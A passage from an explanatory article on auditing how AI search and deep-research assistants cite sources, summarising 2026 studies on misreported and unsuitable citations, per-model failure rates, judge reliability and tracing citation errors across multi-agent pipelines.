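5. Have a model judge the pairs, and judge a random sample by hand to measure the model's errors.
6. Report failures by answer as well as by citation, and count the answers that have no citations.

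The prompt has to be neutral because, as Naboulsi found, asking for sources changes how many a model gives. *Verified Misguidance* prompted models only to search and to answer accurately and comprehensively. It used the models through APIs, so consumer apps built on the same models may cite differently because they have their own instructions. To audit an app, it is better to leave those instructions in place and type the question as a user would.

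Repeating each query matters because the same system cites differently from one run to the next. *CITECHOICE* regenerated answers from identical search results and found that 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a given document changed. Live search adds more variation, so a citation that disappears after an update may have disappeared by chance.

If a statement cites two pages, the judge should read them together. The judge can also count surplus citations in the hand-judged sample. If 10% of 200 sampled citations fail, the true failure rate is probably between 7% and 15%. Citations in the same answer tend to fail together, so 200 citations from 200 answers give a more precise estimate than 200 from 20 answers.

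### Failures by citation and by answer

A low failure rate per citation can still affect many readers. Suppose each citation has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. An answer with ten citations has no failures with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of answers contain at least one. In general, with failure rate p and n citations,

share of answers with a failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

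Real failures aren't independent. In *Verified Misguidance*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misreported its source in 13.1% of judged citations, and its answers averaged 12.7 judged citations each. The formula predicts that 83% of its answers would contain a misreported source, but 63% did. Some answers contained several failures and others none, and the number of citations also varied. An auditor should therefore count the affected answers directly.

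The rate per answer has its own weakness, because an assistant can lower it by citing less. Reporting both rates makes this visible.

### An audit of ten models

*Verified Misguidance*, published in May 2026, describes such an audit and its dataset, CiteTrace. The team took 400 questions from each of 28 question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange, 11,200 in total. It chose subjects that require expertise and in which companies have something to sell, such as medicine, law and home improvement. A proportional sample would have drawn more than 80% of its questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. The results therefore describe a deliberately difficult mix of subjects, not everyday use.

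Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, the team put every question to ten models from five providers. The 112,000 answers contained 1,271,046 citations, and 7.2% of the answers had none. The team fetched the cited pages, removed unusable extracts, and had GPT-4o mini judge the remaining 761,495 citations.

In 30.6% of them, the answer misreported its source. In 24.5%, the main claim was nowhere on the page, and in another 6.1% it came from a different part of the discussion or a context that the page didn't address. This excludes the 7.1% that overstated the source and the 1.1% that contradicted it, because the team counted only the two lowest scores on its five-point scale as failures. A citation that contradicts its source should count as a failure too. Including both groups would raise the rate to 38.8%.

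The team judged 27.1% of citations to be from an unsuitable kind of source. It scored each page by its subject and type of publisher, using a table that 100 experts checked. A personal blog fails for medicine but passes for cooking, and a forum gets the lowest score for medicine and the highest for programming. The scores ignore the quality of the page itself, so an excellent blog post by a cardiologist would fail. In medicine, law and finance, where the table is strictest, 38.3% of citations failed, compared with 21.1% elsewhere.

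A third test checked whether the cited page's purpose matched the question's. On this test, 5.1% of citations failed, such as promotional pages cited for factual questions. Allowing for overlaps, these figures imply that about 53% of citations failed at least one test.

| Model | Judged citations per answer | Misreported | Unsuitable source | Answers with a misreported source | Answers with any failure |
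|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 35.6% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 62.9% | 89.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 6.8 | 18.0% | 31.5% | 56.4% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.2 | 30.0% | 33.5% | 64.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7 | 33.1% | 30.1% | 87.8% | 94.0% |
| Sonar | 11.4 | 34.1% | 30.0% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 8.8 | 40.5% | 24.8% | 90.1% | 95.0% |
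| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 9.0 | 42.6% | 24.6% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.4 | 44.9% | 14.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% |

These are results for spring 2026, and the team warns that the rankings could reverse within a quarter.

### Accurate reporting and suitable sources

Models that reported their sources accurately tended to cite less suitable ones. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions and 5.3% from blogs and social media. The two Claude models took about 12% from official institutions and 32% to 35% from blogs and social media. One possible reason is that a blog post often answers the exact question, so a model can paraphrase it, whereas a model using a government page may have to select and combine figures.

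In one of the team's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, and it accurately reported a fitness company's blog. In a contrasting example, GPT-5 was asked about the severity of Covid-19 and cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the figure that 99.4% of infected people did not die. The judge classed this as fabricated because the figure isn't on the page. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, so GPT-5 had correctly calculated the survival rate from a good source. The Maugham sentence, which requires a subtraction, could fail in the same way.

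The method of extracting statements may also have exaggerated the differences between providers. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the team took the last two sentences before each citation marker, which could include a claim that the citation wasn't meant to support. For Anthropic, it used an API field called "cited_text", which in the blood donation example matches the blog almost word for word. If the field usually contains an excerpt from the page instead of the sentence that the user reads, the judge was partly comparing the page with itself, and Anthropic's measured misreporting rate is too low. The other eight models still show the trade-off, but it is hard to measure with less reliable data from so few providers.

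Builders don't have to choose between citing suitable sources and reporting them accurately. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini on both. Sonar Reasoning Pro's share of misreported citations was 16 percentage points lower than Sonar's, while its share of unsuitable sources was only 1.5 points higher. The two failures were also nearly independent across individual citations, so an unsuitable page was about as likely as any other to be reported accurately.

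Answers with more citations showed a similar pattern. Misreporting fell from roughly 35% in answers with one to five citations to 28% in those with more than 20, while unsuitable sourcing rose from 22% to 31%. The drop in misreporting doesn't show that adding citations makes a model more accurate, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 cites heavily and has a low misreporting rate. It would lower the average for the most heavily cited answers even if the number of citations had no effect. In the Perplexity and Google pairs, the model that cited more also misreported more.

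### How much depends on the provider

The team reports that differences between providers account for 88% of the variance in accurate reporting and 96% of the variance in suitability. These are shares of the variation between models. Across all citations, the choice of model explains only about 9% of the variation in accuracy scores and 4% in suitability scores, so knowing the provider reveals little about whether a particular citation is sound.

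On average, models from the same company still found similar kinds of sources, and switching to a larger or reasoning model changed the mix much less than switching companies did. The team attributes this to each company's search system. That is plausible, but providers also differ in how they train their models and how their APIs return citations, and an outside audit can't separate these causes.

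A small controlled experiment supports the idea that accurate reporting and source selection need different fixes. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop and varied how much of each retrieved paper it could read. Raising the limit from 400 to 1,500 characters increased the share of cited claims that their sources supported from 45% to 58%. The share of relevant papers that the model cited stayed near 40%, because the search had missed many of them. If an audit finds a lot of misreporting, builders can start by giving the model longer excerpts, but unsuitable sources call for changes to the search.

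### Missing pages and the single judge

In CiteTrace, 36.8% of the citations pointed to pages that the team couldn't fetch. Some sites blocked its software, which also couldn't read PDFs. The failure rate was 67.9% for addresses on forums and question-and-answer sites, compared with 19.6% for those on news sites.

The team calls its failure rates lower bounds because many of the missing forum and blog pages would have counted as unsuitable. For medicine, law and finance, it estimates that including the missing pages would add 7 to 9 percentage points to the unsuitable rate. But about a quarter of the missing citations were to PDFs and office documents. The team acknowledges that the missing PDFs were concentrated among research papers and official documents, whose absence makes the measured rate too high. Forums are also highly suitable sources for programming. The measured rate could therefore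 be too high or too low overall.

There is even less reason to treat the misreporting rate as a lower bound. The rate among all 1,271,046 citations would be 18% if every unjudged citation were accurate and 58% if every one were misreported. Both extremes are unrealistic, but they show how much the rate depends on the unjudged citations. The team judged 80% of Anthropic's citations but only 41% of Google's.

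Builders can avoid most of this problem by saving the text the search system gave the model. An outside auditor can save pages as the answers arrive, extract text from PDFs and look for archived copies of dead links. Addresses that never existed should be counted separately from dead links.

GPT-4o mini judged everything, so any systematic error it made affects all the results. It agreed closely with human annotators, but the main sample for checking accurate reporting included just 14 citations per model, too few to show whether the judge was stricter with one provider's style of answer than with another's. The team recommends repeating the work with a judge from a different model family. The Covid-19 example is a reason to include calculations in the human check.

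### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Many research assistants divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. A searcher collects and condenses pages, a researcher turns them into notes, and an orchestrator directs the others and writes the final report. An auditor who checks only the report can find a wrong citation but can't tell which agent to fix.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a method for finding which agent made a citation mistake. The method compares each agent's output with what that agent received, such as Maugham's date of birth with "[1]" and a novel's publication date with "[2]", and distinguishes four kinds of mistake.

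- If it writes "Maugham was 44", that is a hallucination, because its input doesn't support the age.
- If it adds a fact from a note that had no citation, it relies on uncited input.
- If it writes "Maugham was 45" and drops both citations, its output is uncited.
- If it writes "Maugham was 45 [1]", its citations are insufficient.

To trace a faulty sentence in the final report, the method first tests the agent that wrote it. If that agent used its input correctly, the method tests the agent that supplied the supporting text, and continues backwards until it finds a mistake or reaches an original page. This requires a log of everything the agents exchanged, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed product.

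Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The table shows the results for AI-Q. The middle column is based on output sampled from each agent, whether or not that output reached the report.

| AI-Q agent | Output with a mistake | Share of errors in the final report |
|---|---|---|
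| Searcher, excerpts from one page | 3.8% | None reported |
| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, yet the method attributed most of the errors in the final report to the orchestrator, partly because many of the researcher's mistakes never reached the report. The method also stops at the first mistake it finds while working backwards. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% figure may therefore understate the researcher's part.

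About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors involved citations, and the rest were hallucinations. Some MS-Agent reports cited the internal numbers of an agent's notes instead of the original sources, an error that software could correct. In TrajectoryKit, which used a much smaller model throughout, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic cited to a page that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model's strength matters more than how the agents are arranged, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

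Based on these results, they tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One gave the orchestrator excerpts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. Both raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points, from 64.5% to 69.7% with the excerpts and 69.6% with the instruction. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the excerpts and 91.0% with the instruction, and report quality hardly changed. The standard errors for recall were 3 to 4 points, so the recall gains need confirmation on more tasks.

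The automatic tracing is only moderately reliable. On 50 sentences labelled by people, it chose the same error type or verdict as they did 76% of the time. That is good enough to identify the weakest agent from many errors, but a builder should check individual cases by hand.

### Well-cited claims that are false

A research assistant can get many facts right and still cite very badly. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, February 2026) scored three open-source research agents on both factuality and citation integrity. Citation integrity is the harmonic mean of the share of checkable claims that have a citation and the degree to which the cited pages support those claims. An agent that cited only 2% of its claims would score about 4 out of 100 even if 80% of those citations were sound. The factuality score compares the report's main claims with evidence from a new web search, whether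 or not the claims have citations.

| Agent | Citation integrity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research, with GPT-5 | 15.92 | 44.64 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.78 | 58.15 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 1.03 | 55.09 |

Smolagents and Tongyi scored close to zero for citations, mainly because they rarely linked claims to specific sources. LangChain did so more often and had the best citation score, but its sources often did not support the claims, and its factuality score was the worst.

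Ben Avraham and colleagues also tested whether a citation checker would detect false claims that had supporting sources. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and gave each claim a page that supported it. One false claim was that engine oil needs changing every 3,000 miles. As they replaced more of the true claims with false ones, the score from FACT, the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, stayed near 100%, while the factuality score fell almost in line with the share of false claims.

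The experiment was small and designed to defeat a citation checker, but the weakness is real because FACT compares a claim only with the page it cites. The suitability test in *Verified Misguidance* would catch some of these cases, since false claims often come from poor sources, but it would miss an error on an official page. An audit should also check a sample of claims that their cited pages support against independent sources, starting with medical, legal and financial claims that rest on a single page.
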